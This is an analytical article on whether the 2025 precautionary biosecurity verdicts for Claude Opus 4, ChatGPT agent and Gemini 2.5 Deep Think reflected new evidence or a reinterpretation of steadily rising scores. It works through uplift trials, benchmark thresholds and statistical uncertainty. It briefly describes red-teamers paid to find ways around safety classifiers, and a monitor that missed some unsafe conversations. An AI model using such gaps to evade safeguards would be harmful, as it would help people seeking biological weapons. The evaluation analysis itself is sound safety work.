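# Did the 2025 precautionary biology verdicts on AI models rest on new evidence or on a new reading of old evidence?

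## The three verdicts and the possible explanations

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a good deal of biology from the papers, books and online discussions in their training data. Knowledge that helps a student fix a failed experiment could also help someone make a biological weapon. The leading developers therefore test new models for dangerous biological ability before release, and several have published policies that require stronger safeguards at certain levels of ability.

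Until the spring of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had judged that their models were below those levels in biology. Between May and August, each released a model with extra safeguards while declining to conclude that it had reached those levels. Such a decision is a precautionary verdict, and it leaves the state of the evidence unclear. The tests may have shown something new, the companies may have begun to read steadily rising scores more cautiously, or neither may have happened.

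### What each company decided

Anthropic acted first, launching Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stronger set of safeguards in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the step as precautionary and leaves open a return to the weaker standard, ASL-2. Eight weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) records a decision to treat the launch as "High capability", the level in OpenAI's policy that covers meaningful help to novices.

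Google followed with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model that works on several hypotheses at once. Google DeepMind calls its danger line a critical capability level (CCL), and at that time it also set a lower warning line, the alert threshold. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model had reached the alert threshold, but more study was needed to tell whether it had reached the CCL.

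| Date (2025) | Model | Decision | Operative phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Claude Opus 4 | Launch under ASL-3 | "we could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" (Anthropic) |
| 17 July | ChatGPT agent | Launch treated as High capability in biology and chemistry | "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" (OpenAI) |
| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold reached, CCL left open, extra mitigations added | "we cannot rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think has reached" the CCL (Google DeepMind) |

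These phrases mean different things. Anthropic could not show that the weaker safeguards were enough. OpenAI lacked conclusive proof of danger, but it would also lack such proof if the model were harmless, so this alone is no reason for caution. OpenAI gave its reason in the next sentence of the system card, where it described its previous models as "already on the cusp" of High capability and argued that small gains could add up to push a model over the threshold. Google found that its model had reached the warning line but did not decide whether it had reached the danger line.

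Later summaries tend to treat the three verdicts as one. For example, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* describes several companies whose testing "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. That description fits Anthropic and Google better than it fits OpenAI.

### How developers test for biological danger

The verdicts concern uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with some stated alternative. The result depends heavily on the alternative chosen. If volunteers average 20 points on a task with web search and 40 when they also have the model, the uplift over web search is a factor of two. If volunteers with an older chatbot average 32, the model's uplift over that chatbot is only a factor of 1.25. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses unlimited access to the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Google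 DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial that measured uplift by giving people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Each group had only eight to ten people, and nobody did any laboratory work.

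Even so, the design was rare. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compares seven developers and lists such a trial only for Anthropic, although Meta had run an earlier one on its Llama 3 model. OpenAI asked experts to estimate uplift for ChatGPT agent, and Google did the same for Deep Think.

In this debate, a novice is someone with basic scientific training and no specialist experience, but each company words it differently. Anthropic's threshold concerns people with "basic STEM backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. OpenAI includes anyone with a basic *relevant* technical background. Fortune (2025) explained OpenAI's phrase "novice uplift" more loosely, as help for people with limited scientific knowledge. Google's term, "low-resourced actor", describes a person's resources and doesn't specify their training.

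The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 is the ability to "significantly assist" such people in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI's is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards known biological or chemical threats, and Google's is a "substantial increase" in the ability to cause a mass casualty event. None of these thresholds is numerical, so someone has to judge what score on which test amounts to significant, meaningful or substantial help.

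Most of the available tests can support that judgement in only one direction. Google DeepMind's multiple-choice questions are rule-out tests because they cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for severe harm. A model that fails them is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. The research group Epoch AI reached the same view of public benchmarks in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, calling good results "highly ambiguous".

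A high score on a rule-in test would be enough to show that the model had crossed the threshold. A single test can have both a rule-out and a rule-in cutoff. For a set of long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling ASL-3 out, scores above 80% as ruling it in, and scores in between as a reason for more evaluation.

Evaluators call a rule-out test saturated once every new model scores so high that the test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. The word is also used more loosely to mean that scores have little room left to rise. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test from hard laboratory troubleshooting questions on which expert virologists average 22.1%. Anthropic declared the test saturated because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts, while Epoch AI judged it the only one of three common benchmarks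 not yet largely saturated. Scores still had room to rise, so the test could track progress, but it could no longer show that a model was safe. A developer whose rule-out tests have all reached this point can no longer use them to show that its latest model is safe, whether or not the model is dangerous.

Expert red-teaming partly makes up for the limits of question sets. Specialists question a model at length and judge what harmful help it could give. Anthropic set no fixed pass mark for these sessions and asked for a detailed report. Experts may notice an ability that no question set was designed to find, but their judgements are harder to compare between releases because the experts and their expectations may also change.

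Developers often run such tests on a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Otherwise a low score might only reflect refusals, which a determined user might get past. OpenAI treats even these results as a lower bound on the model's capability, because better prompting or tools could improve its performance.

Even after testing, it may be unclear whether a model is safe or dangerous. The company's decision then depends on whether it must show danger before adding safeguards or show safety before leaving them off. Anthropic took the second approach. Under its policy, the higher standard applies even when the company has "not yet determined" that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, made the same point in Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for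 sure this model is risky".

### Three explanations

The simplest possibility is that the results were new in kind, either because a model did something its predecessors could not or because its scores departed from the earlier trend. Some outside testers who examined Opus 4 told Anthropic that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. If observations like that drove the verdicts, the wording of company policy matters less, because a large enough change in ability would have worried a developer under almost any policy.

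Another possible explanation is that scores keep rising at the same pace but the company interprets them differently. It may decide that many small gains add up to a large one, or start to take seriously a worst case that it used to discount. Anthropic described a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes mask the crossing of an important threshold, though it was discussing a test for the next level up, ASL-4. A company might change its interpretation because it understands the danger better, or because it fears for its reputation or expects regulation.

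The verdicts may also have come from applying an unchanged rule to better models. If a company has always required itself to show that its models are safe, and scores keep rising, it will eventually reach a model it cannot clear, even if that model is only an ordinary improvement on the last. This explanation involves neither a jump in ability nor a new reading of the evidence, but outsiders can easily mistake it for either. The safeguards change suddenly, as they would after a jump, and the company talks of precaution, as it would if it had become more nervous. Anthropic later explained its own decision this way, saying that improving performance meant it could "no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic training.

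The explanations can combine, and the right one for Anthropic may be wrong for OpenAI or Google.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer releases six models in turn and gives each the same test of dangerous ability. The danger threshold is 70, and each score has a margin of error of 10 points.

| Release | Score | Plausible range | Shown safe? | Shown dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30–50 | Yes | No |
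| 2 | 48 | 38–58 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 56 | 46–66 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 64 | 54–74 | No | No |
| 5 | 72 | 62–82 | No | No |
| 6 | 80 | 70–90 | No | Yes |

The rule "act unless shown safe" triggers action when *s* + *u* ≥ *L*, where *s* is the score, *u* is the uncertainty and *L* is the danger line. Here that requires a score of at least 60, which is first reached at release 4, whose upper bound is 74. The rule "act when shown dangerous" triggers action when *s* − *u* ≥ *L*. That requires a score of at least 80, which is first reached at release 6, whose lower bound is 70. The two thresholds are 2*u*, or 20 points, apart. Scores rise by 8 points a release, so this gap equals two and a half releases of progress, but with these scores the second rule triggers action two releases after the first.

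Release 4 gained the same 8 points as every other release, and its score is still below the danger line. Anyone who saw only the verdict would wrongly assume there had been a breakthrough between releases 3 and 4.

A change in uncertainty alone can also change the verdict. With better tests and an uncertainty of 5, the cautious rule would not fire until release 5, and the other rule would fire at release 6. With worse tests and an uncertainty of 15, the cautious rule would fire at release 3, and the other would not fire for any of the six releases. A developer whose rule-out tests have saturated is in a position similar to the second case.

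The other two explanations would show up differently in the numbers. If release 4 had jumped to 82, its range would run from 72 to 92 and both rules would apply, so the developer could declare the model dangerous. An uncertain verdict therefore suggests either a smaller jump or something new that the existing tests measure badly. Under a changed reading, a developer might act only on proof of danger up to release 4, then switch to the cautious rule at release 5. Release 4 would have gone out with ordinary safeguards even though it, like release 5, would have failed the cautious rule.

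Real evaluations are more complicated, with many tests, no agreed threshold and no clear error bars. The errors are also probably uneven. If test results are lower bounds on ability, as OpenAI holds, the plausible range extends further above the measured result than below it, so the cautious rule applies sooner.

### Observations that would tell them apart

A break in trend would suggest that the results were new in kind, but only if the test stayed the same, and often it did not. Deloitte, the consultancy that graded Anthropic's acquisition trial, updated its scoring rubric between models, and Anthropic had to restate the older model's result to compare them. OpenAI lowered an earlier score for its o3 model on a laboratory-protocol test after further efforts to remove contamination, where a model can look up an answer instead of working it out. Saturated tests are also of little use, because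 scores are already too close to the maximum to show a jump. The lack of a visible break is therefore only moderate evidence that none occurred.

If a company changed its written rule shortly before a verdict, that would suggest it had changed how it read the evidence, especially if the old wording would have cleared the new model. Unchanged wording would suggest that it was applying the same rule as before. Anthropic's policy at the launch of Opus 4 reserved the weaker standard for models "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, the same words it had used in the previous version. But a company could still interpret "sufficiently far" more or less strictly over time, and OpenAI expressly allows for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

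If a company decided before it had the results, a surprise in the results cannot have been the original cause. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put enhanced protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet found them necessary. A month before ChatGPT agent, OpenAI placed o3 below High and expected upcoming models to reach that level (*Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, 2025). These early decisions fit both of the other explanations. Anyone who had seen scores of 40, 48 and 56 could have predicted that the next model would trigger the cautious rule, and a company that had just changed how it read the evidence could have made the same announcement.

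Different verdicts on equally capable models would suggest that something besides capability determined them. Within one company, that would be a new reading of the evidence or outside pressure, while between companies it could be a difference in where they place the burden of proof. But it is hard to establish that two models are equally capable. Epoch AI considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but could not tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's acquisition trial. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but without ASL-3 safeguards. Those two models are not equally capable, because Sonnet 4 scored lower on the virology tasks and worried the red-teamers less.

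## Anthropic and Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic published enough test results for outsiders to check much of its reasoning. Its *System Card* (2025) covers both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A similar card from February 2025 gives results from many of the same tests for their predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Across the three models, some scores rose sharply and others hardly moved.

### The planning trial

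Anthropic tied its verdict most directly to its planning trial, in which groups of eight to ten people drafted plans for acquiring a bioweapon, with or without Claude. Anthropic recruited the participants through SepalAI and Mercor, two firms that supply contract workers. Participants with Claude could also use its Research tool and extended thinking mode, in which the model reasons for longer before answering.

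The control group, which had only the internet, averaged 25% ± 13. People with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13, and people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11. Dividing by the control group's average, Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53× for Opus 4 and 1.70× for Sonnet 4. Every participant made critical failures, meaning mistakes that would have made the plan fail in practice. In a September 2025 retrospective, Anthropic added that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of these mistakes than the control group.

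Anthropic compared the results with two thresholds from its threat analysis. An uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53×, below the lower threshold, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close" to that threshold that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

Anthropic had already built some caution into these thresholds. It explained in the February card that they came from thinking about a "real-world" trial, in which people would also need materials, hands-on skill and persistence. To be conservative, it applied similar thresholds to a written exercise. This is cautious only if written plans overstate the help people would get in practice, which seems likely but which nobody had measured.

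### How precise the 2.53× figure is

With the control group at 25%, an uplift of 2.8× corresponds to an average score of 70%. The Opus 4 group of about nine people averaged only seven points less. Whether that margin is comfortable depends on how much the averages would change if Anthropic repeated the trial with different people.

Anthropic gave its ± figures without defining them. Suppose that they are standard deviations, which describe how widely individual scores varied, and that each group had nine people. Both are assumptions. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size, here 13/√9, or about 4.3 points. That is 17% of the control group's average and 7% of the Opus 4 group's. For a ratio of two averages, the relative errors combine as follows:

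√(0.17² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.19

The ratio of 2.53 therefore has a standard error of about 0.47. Its 95% interval, the range of values conventionally treated as compatible with the data, is 2.53 ± 1.96 × 0.47, or roughly 1.6 to 3.5. Calculating it on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios better, gives 1.8 to 3.6.

Both intervals contain 2.8 but not 5. On this reading, Anthropic had shown neither that the uplift was acceptable nor that it had reached the level of significant added risk. If the estimate follows a bell curve, about 28% of the curve lies above 2.8. A company that must show safety before leaving safeguards off could reasonably refuse to clear a model on those odds, so Anthropic could have made this decision without ignoring its own threshold.

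If the ± figures are instead 95% margins for the averages, the interval widens to about 1.1 to 3.9, which still contains 2.8 and excludes 5. If they are standard errors, the interval extends past 5, but individual scores would have to be so scattered that most people in the control group had either almost no marks or almost full marks, which is hard to believe.

The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives an interval of roughly 1.1 to 2.3, entirely below the 2.8× line. Anthropic would therefore have reached both of its verdicts if it had cleared a model only when the whole interval was below that line. The company published no such calculation and may have reasoned less formally.

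The groups were also so small that the trial could clear a model well below the 2.8× line but would probably be inconclusive for one just below it. With nine people in each group and this much variation, a model's measured uplift had to be about 2× or less for its interval to stay below 2.8×. To clear a model measured at 2.53×, Anthropic would have needed more than 100 people per group.

### A danger line that nobody could reach

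The upper line of 5× may have been impossible to reach. Epoch AI pointed out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%, and Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores. If the maximum is 100%, a perfect set of plans would have produced an uplift of only 4×.

Anthropic also expressed the upper line as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, again without defining it. Epoch AI suggested this might mean the difference between the two groups' scores divided by the assisted group's score. For scores of 125% and 25%, that is (125 − 25)/125, or 0.8, so the two versions of the line would agree. If raw uplift means the difference between the scores, the assisted group would have needed 105%. Both required scores are above 100%, so the assisted group could not have reached the line with the control group at 25%. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*,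 called the trial's thresholds "absurd".

If scores do stop at 100%, the trial could only show that a model was safe or leave the question open. Opus 4 staying below 5× is then no evidence that it was safe, because a far more dangerous model would have stayed below 5× too. This also helps explain why Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the risk.

In February, Anthropic had used a threshold that people could reach. Before the Sonnet 3.7 trials, it registered an average score of 80% in the assisted group as a sign of ASL-3 capability, and said that scores below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. It did not list these figures among its thresholds in May. The Opus 4 group scored 63%, so the February thresholds would also have left the question open.

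### How much of the jump comes from regrading

Anthropic ran the February trials with two groups, each working for 12 hours over two days. Participants from Sepal averaged 24% ± 9 without a model and 50% ± 21 with a version of Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's own employees averaged 27% ± 9 without the model and 57% ± 20 with it, and one of them scored 91% with the model. The company reported an uplift of about 2.1× for each group.

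Three months later, under Deloitte's updated rubric, Anthropic gave Sonnet 3.7's uplift as 1.53×. The May card therefore shows a rise of 1.00, from 1.53× to 2.53×. Measured from the figure Anthropic published in February, the rise is only about 0.43. The lower score for Sonnet 3.7 accounts for the other 0.57, more than half of the apparent rise.

The 0.43 figure mixes two rubrics, so it is not a reliable measure of the gain. If the rubric update was sound, the fair comparison is between 1.53× and 2.53×, and Opus 4's uplift was about 65% higher than its predecessor's. On that basis, Kaplan could reasonably tell Perrigo that performance with Opus 4 was "significantly greater" than with earlier models. But Anthropic published neither the changes to the rubric nor the restated averages behind the 1.53×, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

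Anthropic kept the 2.8× line when the rubric changed, although a stricter or looser rubric alters what a given ratio means. If the update lowered every model's uplift in the same proportion, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5× under the old rubric, well above the acceptable level. There is no evidence that the change was proportional, and the true figure could be higher or lower. Still, the version of the rubric may have determined whether Opus 4 fell just below the line or clearly above it.

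The conditions may have differed too. Anthropic mentioned the Research tool only in May, so part of the gain may have come from better search rather than a more capable model. A real attacker would have the same tools, but the distinction matters for judging whether the model itself had become much more capable.

The two trials fit a single reading of the evidence. Anthropic found the model "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds in February, when the published uplift was about 0.7 below the 2.8× line, but did not find this in May, when the uplift was about 0.3 below it. Any fixed safety margin between those two distances would have produced both verdicts. However, the February verdict was fairly close. If the February groups also had nine people each, the upper end of the interval was about 2.9 for the Sepal participants and about 2.8 for the employees. Pooling the two sets lowers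 it to about 2.6, which is low enough to clear the model.

### The tests that moved and the tests that did not

The planning trial was one of several tests that Anthropic ran on all three models.

| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Anthropic's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, uplift | 1.53× (first given as 2.1×) | 1.70× | 2.53× | 2.8× or less acceptable, 5× or more significant added risk |
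| Long virology task 1 | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Below 0.5 rules ASL-3 out, above 0.8 rules it in |
| Long virology task 2 | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.72 | Same |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Above experts | Slightly below Sonnet 3.7 | Slightly above Sonnet 3.7 | Expert average of 22.1% |
| Bioweapons knowledge | 18 of 33 (first given as 17) | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Creative biology | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 | No clear line |

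Scores on the long virology tasks changed most clearly. In these tasks, a model uses software tools to complete a realistic process with many steps, including design work and laboratory protocols. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of them, above the rule-in line of 0.8. Taken literally, that score was a positive sign that the model had crossed the capability threshold, but Anthropic wrote only that performance on the two tasks "increases our level of concern".

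Such a literal reading of the cutoff is open to question, because the 0.83 is the best of five attempts and the 0.72 on the other task counts success within five attempts. Anthropic also took the second task's scores from the best performance across several snapshots (versions of a model saved during training). It attributed most of the improvement to the design portion of the tasks, so the scores are weaker evidence of help with laboratory work. They are still the best quantitative evidence that Opus 4 had done something more worrying than its predecessor.

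The size of the rise is harder to establish. In February, Anthropic scored Sonnet 3.7 at 69.7% on a long virology task with 13 parts. In May, it described Sonnet 4 as slightly better than Sonnet 3.7 on both tasks, yet Sonnet 4's scores were only 0.55 and 0.635. The task or the scoring must have changed, so comparing 69.7% directly with 0.83 would understate the improvement.

The results of expert red-teaming also changed. Specialists from Deloitte questioned the models over three days. In February they had judged that Sonnet 3.7 did not warrant ASL-3 protections, but with Opus 4 they saw "substantially increased risk" in certain parts of the process. They still found critical errors. In February, Anthropic had said such errors were enough to prevent real-world success. In May, it wrote that they would do so "for many actors", which allows that some might succeed.

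The outside testers' remark that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" is the most direct support for the idea that the evidence had changed in kind. But Anthropic did not name these testers or say what the difference was. They could have meant that the model had a new ability, or that it was easier to work with over a long conversation. Either could matter to a novice, but the two would imply different things about how sudden the change was.

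Scores on other tests barely changed. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Opus 4 did only slightly better. In March, two months before the verdict, Anthropic reported in *Strategic warning for AI risk* (2025) that Claude had gone from below the experts on such a test to comfortably above them within a year. So beating expert virologists had not been enough to trigger ASL-3. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti noted in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals for Opus 4 on this test, so readers cannot tell whether the small improvement was due to chance.

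Opus 4 did no better than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, on the questions about biological weapons. It beat the experts on 17 of 33, while Anthropic reported Sonnet 3.7's score as 17 in one system card and 18 in the next. Anthropic attributed the test's low reliability to human grading. The threshold for danger was also strange, because a model had to match or beat experts on more than 80% of the questions to reach it, yet one that equalled them on half might already give a novice a great deal of help. Reed and colleagues added that the published description did not make clear whether the questions tested factual recall or reasoning and planning.

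Anthropic's treatment of LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about laboratory research, was inconsistent. In February, it called the test saturated and stopped accepting it as a way to rule out ASL-3. In May, it again set a threshold of human-level performance on all four parts. It reported that Opus 4 reached that level on three but fell well short on reading figures. As Stein-Perlman pointed out, the company did not mention that it had retired the test.

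The tests for ASL-4, which concern help to experts and state programmes, also showed little change. On SecureBio's creative biology questions, the differences between models were within the margins of error. On four of six computational biology tasks, all three models scored below the rule-out threshold. An expert who spent two days with Opus 4 judged it about as capable as a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.7.

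Claude Opus 4's gains were concentrated in long tasks, where a model uses tools or guides a person through many steps. Scores on short questions changed little, partly because some of those tests were already saturated. This pattern looks more like an improvement in applying biological knowledge than a sudden leap in the knowledge itself, and help with applying knowledge is arguably closer to what a novice would need. The evidence is limited because much of it came from small groups and expert judgement, and the automated tests that could have confirmed a break in trend left little room for scores to rise.

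### The decision that came before the results

By February, Anthropic was running out of tests that could clear a model. Sonnet 3.7 had scored above the expert average in virology, LAB-Bench was saturated, and the model's 69.7% on the long virology task fell between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds. Anthropic kept Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 mainly on the basis of the planning trial, the knowledge questions and the red-teamers' work. In Sonnet 3.7's system card, Anthropic wrote that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

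After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put enhanced protections on its next top model whether or not they were required. It said it wanted to be ready to apply the protections before they became necessary, and that it expected to improve them through use and wanted to start early. Before Opus 4's launch, it paid outside researchers to look for ways around its new classifiers, AI systems that check prompts and answers for dangerous content, while they were running on Sonnet 3.7.

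Neither reason depends on Opus 4 being dangerous. A company would want practice with a new safety system whether its next model reached the threshold or fell just short of it. Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that it had "proactively decided" to use ASL-3, and that its policy allows it to apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs.

The advance decision also affected the testing. Anthropic said that it concentrated on ruling out ASL-4 for both new models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. It did not list ruling out ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a focus, so its statement that it could not clear Opus 4 partly reflected its testing priorities. This effect was probably limited, because both models took largely the same tests, and clearly reassuring results for Opus 4 would have been visible.

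Anthropic gave slightly different accounts of why it adopted the ASL-3 safeguards. Its announcement emphasised preparation, while its fuller report on the safeguards said that Opus 4's "clearly superior performance" on key tests meant the company could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic planned the safeguards in advance and then found no reason to drop them. But nobody outside the company can tell what it would have done if Opus 4 had scored like Sonnet 3.7. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three developers' reports they examined, including Anthropic's, gave concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions.

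Given the timing, surprising results from Opus 4 probably did not cause the verdict. Anthropic may have suddenly become more anxious after February, but it more likely applied an unchanged rule, because it had already published the test results that led it to expect to reach the threshold.

### How the explanation changed afterwards

In the September retrospective, Anthropic attributed the decision to improving test performance and did not mention the earlier plan. It also reported some contrary evidence from a small laboratory trial it had run in 2024. Eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and Claude made no detectable difference. Both groups did surprisingly well, which suggested that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many experts had thought.

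That trial had only eight participants and simple tasks, so it could not have settled much. Still, when Anthropic chose ASL-3, its evidence of uplift came from written plans, and its only laboratory evidence showed no uplift. The company also acknowledged a "healthy debate" among its staff over how large the risk was and whether anyone could meaningfully estimate it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a stronger claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He wrote that by mid-2025 the company's measurements showed that models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, and that this led to the decision that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The trial's 2.53× uplift is between double and triple, but it is a ratio of marks for written plans. All of those plans contained critical failures, so the trial did not directly measure anyone's chance of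 success. Anthropic has said that it uses a probabilistic model to translate test results into real-world uplift, and Amodei may have had that model's output in mind. The company has not published the model.

Some outside readers had treated the verdict as a positive finding much earlier. About a week after the launch, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described Opus 4 as the first AI model "to demonstrate a certain level of capability related to bioweapons", a claim Anthropic had been careful not to make.

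### What the verdict on Sonnet 4 shows

Anthropic tested Sonnet 4 at the same time as Opus 4 and left it under ASL-2, although it might have protected both models if it had simply become more nervous about biology. Sonnet 4's results were much closer to Sonnet 3.7's. Its uplift in the planning trial was 1.70×, compared with the restated 1.53× for Sonnet 3.7, and it did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the Virology Capabilities Test. Deloitte's experts found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly less capable than Opus 4.

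The case for clearing Sonnet 4 still had gaps, because the model scored above the rule-out threshold on both long virology tasks. Anthropic wrote, correctly, that the model remained below the rule-in threshold. But a developer that must show safety needs a score below the rule-out threshold, or other evidence to make up for a higher score.

The planning trial was also less cautious for Sonnet 4 than it appears. The interval of 1.1 to 2.3 comes from an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the released model, although Anthropic's general practice was to collect the highest scores from any snapshot. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect the results to change its decision. To reach the 2.8× line, the released model would have needed an uplift about 65% higher than the snapshot's, which is roughly the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 on the updated rubric.

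Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic repeatedly described Sonnet 4 as weaker than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe. This is a fair criticism of the published argument. The comparison with Sonnet 3.7 is more helpful because Anthropic had already cleared that model, but its value depends on how sound that clearance was. Repeating such comparisons also adds risk, because a company that clears each model for being only slightly more capable than the last can eventually clear a dangerous one.

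Anthropic's choice to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 but not Sonnet 4 fits both the test results and the plan it made before seeing them. That plan covered only its most advanced model, so Opus 4 alone would have received the new safeguards even if the tests had played no part. Reassuring scores for Opus 4 or alarming ones for Sonnet 4 would have been a clearer test of Anthropic's reasoning.

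## OpenAI and ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Anthropic had tests on which Opus 4 clearly outscored its predecessor, but OpenAI had less evidence of this kind for ChatGPT agent. ChatGPT agent combined two existing OpenAI products: deep research, which writes long reports from many web sources, and Operator, which controls a web browser. Its model was in the same family as o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had released in April.

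OpenAI reported only "an incremental improvement" over its earlier models and conceded that each recent gain "may appear minor" on its own, but argued that such gains add up. That argument can hold without a breakthrough, but only if there are good grounds for thinking the earlier models were close to the threshold.

Some outside readers missed how tentative the classification was. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...*, said it meant that the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, before quoting OpenAI staff who were less sure. Teran, a biosecurity consultant at the nonprofit NTI, read it more accurately in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, praising OpenAI for choosing the High label "even without definitive evidence of risk".

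### Five months of warnings

In its *Deep Research System Card* of 25 February 2025, OpenAI rated deep research as Medium risk in biology, one level below High. It found that the model "can help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat". It added that several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and that it expected them to gain this ability "in the near future".

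As evidence to the contrary, the same document reports that outside experts who had looked at the test results and briefly used the model judged that it would not fully enable the average novice to create a biological threat. But OpenAI's threshold refers only to "meaningful" assistance, which a model could provide without fully enabling a novice.

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that its Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who review such results, had determined that the models "do not reach the High threshold". OpenAI also repeated the February warning almost word for word, including the phrase "on the cusp" and the forecast that models would soon cross the threshold.

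OpenAI made its forecast firmer on 18 June, when it wrote that "upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology". It also acknowledged that its assessments depended on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a biological weapon. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said more specifically in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that OpenAI expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach that level. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent 29 days after its forecast, on 17 July.

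The June forecast is weaker evidence of foresight than the February one. OpenAI tests a model's biology abilities during training, so by mid-June it may already have seen some results for ChatGPT agent. Both forecasts predicted that a model would cross the threshold, but in July OpenAI did not claim that one had.

OpenAI introduced many of the safeguards before the verdict too. By the launch of o3, it had deployed a monitor, a separate reasoning model that checks for biological danger and can block answers. In a simulation using 309 unsafe conversations from about a thousand hours of red-teaming, the monitor missed four. By June, OpenAI had applied initial versions of its whole protection plan to o3 and other models it still placed below High, and had used the experience to fix problems in its human review process. Anthropic had practised in a similar way on Sonnet 3.7.

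The High classification therefore changed less in practice than one might expect from its name. It made the safeguards compulsory, and OpenAI also strengthened them. On difficult prompts from biosafety specialists, the new model gave a safe answer 88% of the time without help from the monitor, compared with 78% for o4-mini. But much of the system was already running, so a precautionary verdict was probably less of a burden on OpenAI in July than it would have been in February.

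### The argument from small steps

OpenAI compares its models with a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. The threshold is therefore a level of capability, and small gains can add up to cross it.

Let *c* be a model's capability above the 2021 baseline, *L* the threshold and *d* the average gain per release. The number of further releases needed to reach the threshold is about

(*L* − *c*) / *d*

If each model improves on the last by a small amount *d*, the models will still cross the threshold, only later, provided that the gains continue. Comparing each model only with the one before could miss this, because a gain of *d* might never look alarming. Anthropic's reasoning about Sonnet 4 carries the same risk. OpenAI's cumulative argument avoids this mistake and is sound for the threshold OpenAI actually wrote.

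However, the argument doesn't show which release crossed the threshold. That would require values for *L* and *c*, and OpenAI has published neither. The first to cross may have been ChatGPT agent, o3 or deep research before it, or a later release. "Meaningful" is also vague enough that there may be no exact crossing point.

A company can still act sensibly without knowing that point. Suppose a developer expects the crossing to happen at one of its next ten releases, each equally likely. The chance that it has already happened rises from 10% after the first release to 50% after the fifth. Each release adds only ten percentage points, so a developer who looks at one release at a time may never see a reason to act.

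A developer who watches the total needs a cutoff. Let *M* be the loss from missing a crossing and *S* the loss from unnecessary safeguards. If the safeguards work, they are worthwhile once the probability of a crossing exceeds *S* / (*S* + *M*). If *M* is nine times *S*, the cutoff is 10%, which the developer in this example reaches at the first release. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It is reasonable to act at a low probability when the stakes are that high.

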